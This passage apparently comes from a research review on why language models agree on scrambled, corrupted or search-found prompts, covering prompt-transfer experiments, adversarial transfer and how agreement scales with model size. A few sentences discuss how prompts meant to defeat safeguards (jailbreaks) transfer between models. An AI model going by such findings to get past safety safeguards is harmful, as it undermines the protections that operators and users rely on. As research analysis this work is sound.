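The limit η is tightest when r = √(2δ/M), provided this is within R, where it equals 2√(2Mδ). With δ = 0.02 and M = 1, r is 0.2 and η is 0.4. Under the other two conditions, this limit on slopes implies a limit on the difference in marginal influence, which tends to zero as δ and M do.

The theorem covers texts on which the models' logits are already close, and concludes that their sensitivities are close on the same texts. It doesn't predict close logits on shuffled or random text. Beyond the texts themselves, it covers only inputs made by shifting one embedding by less than R, and it assumes the logits are close there too. A typo replaces at least one embedding with another that may be much farther than R away, and shuffling replaces nearly all of them. The theorem also treats both models as functions of the same embeddings, although separately trained models each learn their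 own.

If smoothness continued to hold beyond R, the models' logits at a distance r from the text would differ by at most δ + ηr + Mr². In the example, this guaranteed limit would rise quickly, from 0.02 on the text itself to 1.42 at a distance of 1.

The decay condition is doubtful too. In the researchers' measurements, a token's influence fell roughly as one over its distance raised to a power between one half and two thirds. If this held for texts of any length, the total influence of distant tokens would grow without limit as texts got longer. Maiorca and colleagues note that a version of the proof with squared block sizes doesn't need this condition.

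The experiments fit the theorem's main idea. Among 26 pairs of models that share a tokenizer, those with closer logits had more similar marginal influence (the rank correlation between logit gap and similarity was −0.88). Pythia-410M's marginal attention also came to agree with that of four finished models from other families as it trained. Agreement stayed near zero until Pythia's loss fell below that of a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before, and was 0.84 at the end of training.

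Neither experiment used scrambled text. Measuring the logit gap on shuffled words would show whether the Pythia models still make similar predictions on such text. If they do, that could explain their agreement of 0.72.

### After one unexpected token

*How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (Bau and Andreas, 2021) offers another explanation, for inputs that are further from the training data but more mildly corrupted. It studies what models predict after a single unexpected token, as in "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate", and compares them with two simple predictors. The local predictor, L, uses only the last token, "ate". The global predictor, G, uses everything before that token and averages over the tokens that could plausibly have appeared in its place.

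In each language, one of the two predictors described the models' behaviour fairly well, but a blend of both was often better:

probability of token t ∝ G(t)^a × L(t)^b

The exponents a and b set the weight of each predictor. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, it favours tokens that fit both contexts. Suppose L gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, while G gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. With both exponents at 0.5, the blend is (0.31, 0.31, 0.38), so the third token becomes the most likely even though neither predictor ranked it first.

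Bau and Andreas trained small transformers and recurrent networks, an older architecture, on English, Finnish, Mandarin and artificial languages with known rules. In the natural languages, they cut off new sentences at a random point and added a common token that the model considered unlikely there. The local predictor alone was closer to the models' outputs than the global predictor alone in English and the artificial languages, but further from them in Finnish and Mandarin. In several cases, the blend of the two was nearly as close to a model's outputs as a second copy of that model trained from a different random start. This comparison slightly favours the blend, because the researchers chose its exponents using the test data.

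The blend might explain how models can agree on a combination that none of them has seen. L and G are predictions for ordinary contexts, where a low loss pushes models towards the same probabilities. If models combine L and G with similar exponents, they will also agree after the unexpected token.

If the exponents differ, the models may disagree even though they learned the same L and G. In the example, exponents of 0.9 for L and 0.1 for G produce (0.54, 0.13, 0.33), while the reverse produces (0.13, 0.54, 0.33), a total variation distance of 0.41. Training methods can affect the balance between L and G. Randomly setting some activations to zero during training made models rely more on local context, and replacing input tokens at random made them rely on it less in the artificial languages. Both effects were small.

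Bau and Andreas also prove that this kind of blending is expected in a simple log-linear model if the local and global contexts each predict almost as well alone as together. If either alone falls short by at most ε, and training penalises large weights with strength λ, the blend is off by at most e^(4ε/λ) − 1. For this bound to be below 0.1, ε must be less than about 2.4% of λ. They acknowledge that the bound is weak and that the simple model may not represent context as deep networks do.

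The experiments also leave everything before the unexpected token intact. In shuffled text, the global context is disrupted too, so models may rely on the last token and overall token frequencies. They could then agree simply because they have both learned which tokens usually follow the last one. Comparing each model's output on shuffled text with a bigram model's would test this.

### Recovering the original meaning

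Corrupted text often has only one sensible reading, and two good models may agree because both find it. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, examined how much information English loses when the letters within words are scrambled but the first and last stay in place. This makes "form" and "from" indistinguishable, but only 1,372 of the 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words, become indistinguishable from another word.

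Scrambling all the letters made 13,904 distinct words ambiguous. These are only 1.3% of the vocabulary, but they include very common words such as "who" and "how". Multiplying their number by their average frequency gives about 36 million occurrences, over a third of the corpus. Readability then depends mainly on context. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word and used BERT, an older model that fills in gaps, to choose among the candidates. It chose correctly about 97% of the time in both conditions. The rest of the sentence was unscrambled, so accuracy on fully scrambled text would probably be lower.

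Models can recover from corrupted input even if they never saw any in training. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. The larger model still predicted the next number about half the time when 40% of the sequence was corrupted. Such sequences are very redundant, because a few intact numbers reveal the rule. Ordinary prose is also redundant, but less so.

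Garg and Beck tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, common-sense and reading-comprehension questions. They deleted words, replaced words with function words, shuffled letters or inserted irrelevant sentences. Accuracy fell as the damage increased, and deleting or replacing words lowered it most.

The researchers moved a model's activations from their clean values to their corrupted ones and compared the actual change in the correct answer's logit with a straight-line prediction from the slope at the start. The prediction was fairly accurate when the model still answered correctly, but its error was roughly four to eight times as large when the model failed.

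This matters for the Jacobian theorem, which requires smooth models. Smoothness may be most plausible on damaged text that a model can still read, and least plausible on text it can no longer read. The evidence is indirect, because Garg and Beck changed activations inside the model, while the theorem concerns the input embeddings.

They also tested each model separately and did not measure agreement between models. Two models would often agree simply because both answered correctly, so comparing their answers would require a measure such as CAPA, which discounts this kind of agreement.

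Garg and Beck left the answer options in their multiple-choice questions undamaged, so two models could also agree by picking the option that looks most plausible without the question. Showing the models only the options would give a baseline for this kind of agreement. In the forced-choice test with random strings, by contrast, the models had no original question to recover.

Agreement on sentences of invented words is also less likely to come from a shared correct reading. A reader can guess from the grammar of "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax" that the blickit ended up with the dax. *CxMP* (2026), which tests whether language models understand grammatical constructions, cites this sentence as an example of meaning without familiar words. But when the researchers replaced the test's content words with pseudowords, scores dropped markedly for every construction. The RSA of 0.34 that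 Wu and Khosla found for such sentences may therefore reflect shared function words, repeated pseudowords and sentence length more than a shared understanding of the grammar.

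## Prompts found by search, and whether they transfer between models

Unlike a random string generator, a search program chooses prompts based on the responses of one model, the source model. It scores a string just as highly for exploiting that model's peculiarities as for using something that works on models in general.

Suppose a string's effect on each of two models follows a bell curve over all candidate strings, with a correlation of r between the models. If a string's effect is z standard deviations above the mean on the source model, its expected effect on the target model is r × z standard deviations above the mean. The best of a million random candidates is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean on the source. With r = 0.3, its expected effect on the target is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is still higher than for 93% of strings. Search programs don't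 draw candidates at random, but the effect should still shrink on the new model, and some of it can survive even if the two models respond to most strings quite differently.

### Unreadable twins of readable prompts

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that make a model reply as it would to a given readable prompt. They measured the distance between a readable prompt p and a searched string s by

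KL(p‖s) = average over replies d to p of [ln P(d | p) − ln P(d | s)]

The KL divergence between two prompts, taken over whole replies, measures how differently one model responds to them. For each prompt, the chat model Vicuna-7B generated 100 replies, and a search then looked for the string that made those replies most probable. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7 nats from the original prompt. GPT-4, asked to guess the prompt from the replies, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4 nats. The string found by search is partly readable, since it contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess left out the number.

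Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 of Vicuna-7B's strings to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B, and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 3 how well each reply answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B got the top rating on 71 strings. The other 13 models averaged 60, from 36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 75 for Gemini Pro.

That is a small loss, but the ratings include no control prompts, and the searches started from GPT-4's readable guesses. Many of the resulting strings kept whole phrases from those guesses, and one search returned its guess unchanged, a plain English question about the meaning of a saying. Rescaled transfer would be (60 − 50)/(71 − 50), or 0.48, if the leftover English alone would get the top rating on 50 of the 100 prompts, and 0.82 if it would do so on only 10.

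A second experiment, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, started the search from arbitrary tokens rather than English. The measure of transfer was each string's divergence on the target model divided by its divergence on the source model. By this ratio, strings from larger models transferred well to smaller ones, but strings from smaller models transferred poorly to larger ones.

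The choice of denominator produces most of this difference. Even with strings searched on the model itself, the divergence was 13.3 nats for the smallest model and 19.7 for the largest, so the smallest is simply easier to match. Dividing by the divergence of the target's own strings gives a different picture:

| Source → target | Divergence on target | Relative to source's own | Relative to target's own |
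|---|---|---|---|
| 70M → 6.9B | 28.5 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| 6.9B → 70M | 18.0 | 0.91 | 1.35 |

Across all model pairs, strings transferred from a smaller model had a divergence 25% higher than the target model's own strings, and those from a larger model had a divergence 24% higher. The experiment did not measure how far an unrelated prompt would diverge from the original, so it is unclear whether these increases are small.

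### Selecting on more than one model

Some researchers search on several models at once, hoping to find prompts that work more widely. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, tested this with 15 older models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. For each of 41 relations, they searched for a five-token prompt that gets a model to complete facts, such as that Dante was born in Florence. With prompts searched on BERT-base, BERT-base answered 50.1% correctly and BERT-large 47.0%, but the smallest GPT-2 only 4.7%.

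In a variant of the search, BERT-base generated candidate prompts and T5-large selected among them. The table shows the average accuracy of the 13 models used for neither step.

| Prompts | Accuracy on 13 other models |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 20.5% |
| Searched on BERT-base | 24.7% |
| Proposed by BERT-base, chosen by T5-large | 27.4% |
| Searched on each target separately | 30.7% |
| No prompt: always the relation's most common answer | 26.9% |

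The searched prompts transferred well enough to beat hand-written ones, and the second model improved them further. But always giving the most common answer would have done better than BERT-base's prompts and almost as well as the mixed ones. This baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the test answers to find the most common one, but it still matters because a prompt can raise accuracy by pushing a model towards a frequent answer, whatever the subject of the fact. *Unnatural language processing* found an example of this when it tested prompts on untrained copies of a model. Searched token prompts almost never produced a correct answer, and searched vectors, which replace the tokens with arbitrary numbers, at best made the network give the most common answer.

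The improvement also depended on which models the researchers combined. When GPT-2 medium chose among BERT-base's candidates, average accuracy over all 15 models barely changed (27.0% against 26.9%). When it chose among T5-large's candidates, average accuracy fell from 18.9% to 16.0%.

When selecting strings on several models works, it changes what a transfer rate means. Suppose 10% of the strings that work on model A exploit something most models share, and each has a 90% chance of working on any other model. The rest exploit a quirk of A and have a 5% chance. Of all the strings that work on A, 13.5% will work on model C. Among those that also work on model B, two thirds are of the shared kind, so 62% will work on C. The models are the same in both cases, and only the selection differs. The 62% rate shows that a search can find strings that transfer widely, but it greatly overstates how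 often a string selected on one model would work on another.

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a search to rewrite short passages as noisy strings. The search started with each passage's words, shuffled and with exclamation marks inserted. At each step, it kept the string from which Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B together were most likely to reconstruct the passage. Models then answered plain English questions about the final string. One set of passages describes invented entities, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and the other consists of 100 easy arithmetic problems.

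| Questions | Models | Original passage | Shuffled words | Searched string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities | two source models | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Invented entities | five other models | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic | two source models | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Arithmetic | five other models | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Duan and colleagues report that with the searched strings, models recovered 82.0% of their ordinary accuracy on invented entities and 61.6% on arithmetic, matching the results for the five other models. Shuffled words alone recover about 55% and 30%. It is fairer to measure how much of the gap between the shuffled words and the original passage the searched strings close, which is about 60% for invented entities and 45% for arithmetic. There are no results for strings selected on a single model, so nobody can tell how much the joint selection contributed.

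On the arithmetic problems, the five other models gained more from the searched strings than the source models did. Rescaled transfer is above 6 here because it takes the source models' success as its ceiling, and these source models were weak at arithmetic. This pattern fits better with the strings being badly damaged text, from which a more capable model can recover more, than with their exploiting quirks of Mistral and Vicuna. Models don't need post-training to make use of the strings. Given eight worked examples in ordinary English, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B kept 53% and 48% of their accuracy on the arithmetic set.

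### Irrelevant and gibberish instructions

Search can also find prompts that are readable but unrelated to the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions about personas, rituals or style, rejected any that contained words related to the task, and kept those that most improved another model's accuracy. They tried the instructions found for OLMo-3-7B on two smaller models and concluded that such prompts generally transfer poorly.

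Raw accuracy can't show whether a prompt transfers, because the smaller models are worse at the tasks in general. With OLMo's own searched prompt, OLMo scored 89.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and the smaller models scored 37.8% and 36.5%. The paper also reports how each target model scored with its own searched prompts and with seven general-purpose prompts, such as a request to reason step by step, and these scores allow a better comparison.

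| Test and target | Searched on OLMo | Searched on target | Average of seven ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 37.8 | 53.2 | 40.8 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| MATH500, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 23.7 | 24.7 | 12.4 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 20.7 | 19.9 |
| MedQA, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.0 | 40.2 | 39.3 |
| MedQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 38.4 | 40.4 | 38.1 |

In four of the six rows, even the target's own searched prompt beats the ordinary ones by no more than about two points, so there was hardly any effect to transfer. The other two rows, both for Qwen, conflict, so the experiment doesn't settle whether searched prompts transfer between models. OLMo's prompt did worse than the ordinary ones on GSM8K, but on the harder MATH500 problems it kept about 92% of the benefit that Qwen's own prompt gave.

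Batorski and colleagues also searched for gibberish instructions, made up mostly of digits, punctuation and consonant clusters, with just enough English to specify the answer format. On a set of difficult science questions, these raised accuracy about as much as the readable irrelevant instructions did, but they were usually much worse than the readable ones at making a model always choose option A. The researchers searched for each gibberish prompt on the same model that then used it. The results therefore show that gibberish can influence each of the four models, but not whether the models respond to the same gibberish.

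None of these four experiments has the full set of controls that a transfer rate needs.

| Prompts | No added prompt | Random string | Found prompt shuffled | Success on source | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins of readable prompts | no | no | only within one model | yes | none |
| Fact retrieval | no | no | only on the source | yes | most common answer, hand-written prompts |
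| Rewritten passages | no | no | no | yes | original words shuffled |
| Irrelevant instructions | no | no | no | yes | seven ordinary prompts |

The lack of a comparison with a random string matters most for the twins, because a judge rates free text and might reward any reply on roughly the right topic. It matters less for fact retrieval, since a random string is very unlikely to make a model name the right city. Prompts meant to defeat safeguards have transferred unreliably. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even models with the same training can fail on different prompts.

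### How much of the transfer is ordinary reading

If searched prompts transfer because they contain recognisable words, their success is an extension of the agreement that models show on corrupted text. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that 81.7% of the words in their fact-retrieval prompts searched on BERT-base were real English, compared with 86.0% in the mixed prompts that transferred better. They suggest that search programs often join word fragments into non-words, which transfer less well because another model's tokenizer may split them differently.

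Prompts with more real words did not always transfer better. The prompts that BERT-base proposed and GPT-2 medium chose had the highest share of real words, 88.6%, but transferred hardly better than those BERT-base both proposed and chose. The prompts that transferred better were also less similar in meaning to hand-written prompts for the same relation, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Real words may therefore help a prompt work with a different tokenizer without making it more meaningful.

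More direct evidence comes from taking searched prompts apart. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia. They obtained 208 and then deleted and replaced tokens one at a time. The tokens fell into four groups:

- The last token, which they could almost never remove or replace without changing the continuation. It usually led into the continuation as naturally as in ordinary text.
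- Keywords with a loose connection to the topic, which tolerated only a few substitutes, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".
- Fillers, which had to be present but could be almost anything.
- Tokens that the model ignored. In 73% of the prompts the researchers could delete at least one token with no effect, and on average they removed 2.6 of the ten.

One prompt contained "autoimmune", "antibodies" and a final "they", and the model continued it with "attack the body's own tissues". Any model trained on English could plausibly do the same. The four researchers also marked which tokens looked important. These tokens had a median of 2 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, compared with 15 for the other tokens, so people can partly read these prompts too.

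If this analysis is right, the keywords and the last token should carry over to other models, while the fillers, which may depend on how one model combines its inputs, should not. Transfer experiments could test this by removing everything except the keywords and the last token, which should lower a prompt's success much more on the source model than on the target. In Melamed and colleagues' experiments, replacing a token with an "unknown" marker generally changed a model's replies more for a searched prompt than for a readable one, which suggests that the unreadable parts matter on the source model. Token order had a less consistent effect. Shuffling the tokens disturbed the Pythia models less for searched prompts than for readable ones, but it disturbed Mistral-7B more.

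### Whether internal similarity predicts transfer

It seems natural to expect that a prompt will transfer between models with similar activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show why this depends on where the change is made. Take a model that computes a vector φ(x) from its input and reads off its output with weights w, and a second model that does the same with transformed vectors:

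f(x) = w · φ(x)

f′(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = f(x)

Here Q is any invertible matrix. The two models give the same output for every input, so any change to the input has the same effect on both. But adding the same vector δ to both models' internal activations changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the vector of its length that most increases the first output, the two outputs move in opposite directions half the time. The ratio of the second change to the first has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√H, which is 0.016 at a width of 4,096.

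The usual similarity measures ignore rotation, so two models can have a perfect score even when an internal change made for one has almost no effect on the other. Transferring the change would require passing it through the map between the models, adding Q⁻¹δ instead of δ.

The researchers found the same contrast in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the images that made one classifier choose a particular wrong label worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Changes to the activations mostly failed to transfer, with occasional exceptions at the first layer tested. Searching on up to seven classifiers at once did not noticeably improve transfer, so searching on several models together does not always find changes that work on others.

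The proof doesn't give grounds for expecting a searched text prompt to transfer, even though such a prompt is a change to the input. The proof assumes that the two models compute the same function on every input, and a transfer experiment tests whether they match on searched strings.

Even within a single model, activations can also be a poor guide to whether two prompts will produce the same answer. *Unnatural language processing* compared pairs of prompts for the same fact-retrieval task in two OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For each pair, it measured how far the prompts activated the same internal units and how often they produced the same answer. The correlation between the two measures was 0.53 to 0.66 when both prompts were of the same type, such as hand-written, but −0.04 to 0.13 when they were of different types, such as one hand-written and one found by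 search. A prompt found by search can therefore produce the same answer through different internal units, and activations recorded on ordinary prompts may be of little use in predicting how a model will respond to searched ones. This evidence is indirect because the study never compared the two models with each other.

Few studies compare models directly. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) computed CKA for many image networks and found moderate similarity across architectures, but the success of some transferred changes varied widely. In language models, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) links transfer to nearest-neighbour overlap. The researchers chose a setting of the overlap measure because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is.

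Even a firm correlation between representational similarity and prompt transfer would leave the cause of transfer unclear. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether models become similar because they share training data or tasks. A later version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, reports that both kinds of overlap are associated with higher similarity in many of its settings. Shared training text could teach two models to respond to the same keywords, and so make prompts transfer between them whether or not their activations are arranged alike. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare pairs of models with equally similar training data but different representational similarity scores, and measure those scores on the searched prompts as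 well as on ordinary text.

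## How agreement changes with model size

A large released model usually differs from a small one in more than its number of parameters. It has often been trained on more text, it scores higher on tests, and its developer has often put more work into post-training. Any of these four differences could make two models agree more. Extra parameters let a model fit its training distribution more closely, and extra text makes two developers' training sets overlap more. Two capable models will often agree because both are right, and similar post-training can teach models the same habits whatever their size. A trend in agreement across released models therefore rarely shows which difference is responsible.

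The Pythia models come close to isolating the effect of parameter count, because all sizes were trained on the same text for the same number of steps, with the same tokenizer and no post-training. However, capability still rises with size, because the larger models reach a lower loss.

### Copies of one model at five sizes

Fehlauer and colleagues compared Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with five seeds per size, on 4,662 tokens of ordinary text. They measured the average KL divergence between the next-token predictions of two copies of the same size. It went through four phases during training:

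1. Uniform phase, to about step 16. All copies give nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence hardly changes.
2. Sharp convergence, steps 16 to 256. The copies learn how common each token is and become much more alike.
3. Sharp divergence, steps 256 to 2,000. The copies begin to use context, each in its own way, and move apart.
4. Slow reconvergence, from about step 2,000. The copies gradually become more alike again, and larger ones do so faster.

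The loss fell throughout, even while the copies' predictions were becoming less alike. This is possible because two models can both get closer to the true probabilities while making different errors. Suppose the true probabilities of three tokens are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Two copies that both predict (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) have an excess loss of 0.15 nats and a divergence of zero. If they later predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), their excess loss has fallen to 0.06 nats, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.22 nats.

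The smallest models never really reconverged. Their divergence levelled off after the third phase, and they ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution, but they did not test why. Limited capacity may be the reason. A small model can learn only some of the patterns in its training text, and models trained from different seeds may learn different ones. Larger models can learn more of the patterns, which leaves less room for them to differ in what they learn.

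Another possible explanation involves induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Reconvergence began at about the time the models became better at using distant context, which researchers take as a sign that these heads have formed. Fehlauer and colleagues think the heads may stabilise training, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish that. Learning rates also differ between some of the sizes, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the three smallest models had the same learning rate and still converged to different degrees.

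The choice of seeds may have weakened the trend. The five seeds include seed 3, which van der Wal and colleagues had flagged as an outlier at 410 million parameters. It appears in four of the ten pairs at that size, so the average may underestimate how alike the largest models are.

The divergence also followed broadly the same phases on another test, in which the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in gaps in a text, showed the last two phases. Its published checkpoints skip the first 20,000 training steps, so the earlier phases could not appear.

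### What rare tokens suggest about unusual inputs

Copies reconverged well where the next token was frequent or a function word, but less well where it was a noun, adjective or verb. On rare tokens, they ended up further apart than they had started. Divergence was about 225 times as high where the next token was "LEY" as where it was "ptions", an ending that the preceding letters nearly determine.

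Unpredictability explains only part of this. The copies agreed closely on tokens that were very easy for the finished model to predict, but they diverged about as much on tokens with a surprisal of 1 bit as on tokens with 8 bits or more. Frequency still mattered in a regression that controlled for part of speech and model size. These results suggest that copies differ most where they had the fewest training examples.

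Even if that is true, the models may not differ more on random strings than on rare tokens, though training gives hardly any examples of such strings. The rare-token result is about rare next tokens, which can follow ordinary text, as when a sentence ends in a rare surname. In a random string, the context itself is unusual.

An unusual context could also make copies agree more. A model that can't use the context may fall back on token frequencies, and copies were most alike during the phase when they had learned little else. The same experiment therefore supports predicting that copies will disagree on random strings if each still responds to the context in its own way, and that they will agree if they all ignore it. Size could matter in either case, since a larger model might find more usable patterns in a string or be better at detecting that there are none.

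### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

Across released models, agreement varies most clearly with accuracy. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The table shows its predictions for two models from different companies. For the Hugging Face leaderboard, the predictions also assume that the two models have different architectures and are of average size.

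| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face, 349 models | HELM, 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation below average | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Both average | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both one standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Uniform guessing among wrong answers | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The effect is much larger on HELM than on the Hugging Face leaderboard. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues drew the Hugging Face models from the 500 most accurate on the leaderboard, which narrows their range of accuracy. On that leaderboard, sharing an architecture added 0.076 to the agreement rate and sharing a company added 0.066, both more than accuracy added.

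The number of parameters had almost no separate effect on agreement. Making both models one standard deviation larger, on a logarithmic scale, raised agreement by 0.003. The difference in their sizes had a larger effect, with one extra standard deviation lowering agreement by 0.02. But these figures come from a regression that compares pairs with the same accuracy, so they exclude any increase in agreement that extra parameters produce by making models more accurate. We also can't use them to predict how agreement would change if a developer added parameters and kept everything else the same. The regression treats 60,726 pairs from 349 models as independent, so its estimates of these small effects are less precise than they appear.

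Some of the trend could come from mistakes in the answer key. Two accurate models are both marked wrong on few questions, and the key may be wrong for a larger share of those questions. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions and two strong models answer all of these correctly. If both models are marked wrong on 10% of questions, a fifth of their shared errors are actually correct answers. For two weak models that are both marked wrong on 40% of questions, at most a twentieth are. If each pair matches on 40% of its other shared errors, the strong models will score 0.52 and the weak ones at most 0.43, even though the strong models are no more alike on genuine mistakes.

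Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, and on most of the reasoning tasks in a second test. Similarity was nearly the same on easy and hard questions, apart from a slight rise on the hardest, so question difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

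However, the trend was flat and noisy with JS divergence. That measure also reflects agreement on right answers and differences in confidence, so models can make more similar mistakes without their full distributions becoming more similar. This matters for random strings because there are no mistakes to compare, so researchers would have to use a measure such as JS divergence.

More fundamentally, the result may not apply to inputs without right answers. A capable model that gets a physics question wrong has often followed a plausible but mistaken line of reasoning, which another capable model may follow too, whereas a weak model may just guess. A random string offers no such line of reasoning. Capable models might still agree more if they applied a simple rule more consistently, such as choosing an option letter that appears in the string, or they might agree less if they found more varied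 ways to interpret it. We can't predict which from their accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Changes that one model ignores

Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, made small changes to ordinary sentences by replacing words with synonyms or swapping letters within words. They chose the changes that least affected a reference model's output probabilities, then gave the altered sentences to a second model, the target. The task was to label film reviews as positive or negative.

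One measure was ordinary agreement, the share of altered sentences to which both models gave the same label. The other, which they call Hard-SCoPE, is

share of sentences where target's label for the altered version = target's label for the original

calculated over changes that left the reference model's label the same. The two models can disagree about every sentence and still have a perfect Hard-SCoPE, as long as neither changes its label.

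The researchers compared five sizes of BERT, from two layers to twelve. The two measures gave different results for synonyms:

| Reference model | Agreement on altered sentences | Hard-SCoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest BERT | Higher for targets of similar size | Tended to rise with target size |
| Largest BERT | Rose with target size | Rose with target size |
| Average over all references | About the same for all targets | Highest for large targets |

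Agreement depended on how close the two models were in size, while Hard-SCoPE depended mainly on the size of the target model. Rawal and Toneva conclude that large models share many of the invariances of models of any size, but that small models share the invariances of large models less well.

A simpler explanation is that large models are less sensitive to synonym changes in general. Suppose a large target keeps its label after 95% of all synonym changes and a small one after 85%. Even if the reference model made no difference, their Hard-SCoPEs would be 0.95 and 0.85. A target that always answered "positive" would score 1. Showing that a target shares something specific with the reference model would require comparing these scores with the target's scores on random synonym changes.

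They also compared a fine-tuned GPT-2 with four of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which had roughly 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger models generally kept their labels more often after changes that didn't affect GPT-2. The two largest, at about 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, were equally accurate on the original sentences (94%), yet the larger one kept its labels clearly more often. Comparisons like this, between models that differ in size but have the same measured accuracy, are rare. But this one used only 100 sentences, so a rate of 90% would have a standard error of three percentage points, and an easy sentiment test is a poor measure of overall capability.

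Two later OpenAI models show that training matters as well. Text-davinci-002 was fine-tuned with supervised learning and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. Their Hard-SCoPEs were similar, but on a softer measure, which also compares how the probabilities change, text-davinci-003 was considerably closer to GPT-2 than text-davinci-002 was.

The trends with model size may not extend to badly damaged text, because these inputs are only slightly unusual. A film review with one word replaced by a synonym is still close to the training data and has a right answer.

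### Size in the noise, attention and random-string studies

Studies of more unusual inputs include models of many sizes, but their sets of models are poorly suited to finding a size trend. Tao and colleagues tested 18 models and measured how far each model's predictions for individual sentences shifted after word deletions or character noise. The choice of model explained 0.7% of the variation in these shifts for word deletions and 4.6% for character noise. Size can't explain more than that, because it is only one of the ways the models differ. These shares are small partly because sentences vary so much, so the models' averages could still show a clear trend with size.

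Their seven Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer and cover the full range of sizes, which helps in looking for such a trend, but only five are instruction-tuned. Those five have 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the other two have 1.5 and 7 billion. Only a comparison among the five would separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning. Even then, a trend would describe how far each model's predictions shift, not how much the models agree.

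The Pythia panel in Maiorca and colleagues' study of attention is better suited to the question, but its average over all pairs on random token ids can't show whether the larger models agree more than the smaller ones. On ordinary text, Pythia-410M's agreement with models from other families rose greatly as it trained, so agreement can increase greatly without a change in size.

The forced-choice test with random strings included only two model families, with two sizes from each, which is too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of family.

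Strings that Melamed and colleagues found by search transferred about equally well from smaller to larger Pythia models and from larger to smaller ones. This is the closest existing result on unreadable inputs, but it doesn't show whether two large models agree more than two small ones.

### Post-training as a rival explanation

Post-training can change agreement a great deal while size stays fixed. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3-7B with two models of similar size and accuracy. Its CAPA with Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base models and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.02 and 0.16. They also found that similarity rises more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

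*The One-Word Census* asked a larger panel of models 96 questions like the one about trees. It measured how surprising each model's answers were, given the other models' answers. A model scores one bit lower if its answers are, on average, twice as common among the other models. The 11 small open models averaged 2.33 bits and the 53 models from leading American labs averaged 1.54, so larger models appear to agree more.

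The rest of the data suggests that factors other than size affect agreement. Removing 17 small or fast models from the major labs' 87 barely changed the most common answer's average share, which went from 0.64 to 0.65. Two DeepSeek models built on the same base model scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits, so later training alone accounts for that gap. Among 25 models that allow users to switch reasoning off, switching it off raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. Having reasoning on by default can therefore make newer models look more alike.

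The study also followed three open models through post-training. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally reinforcement learning.

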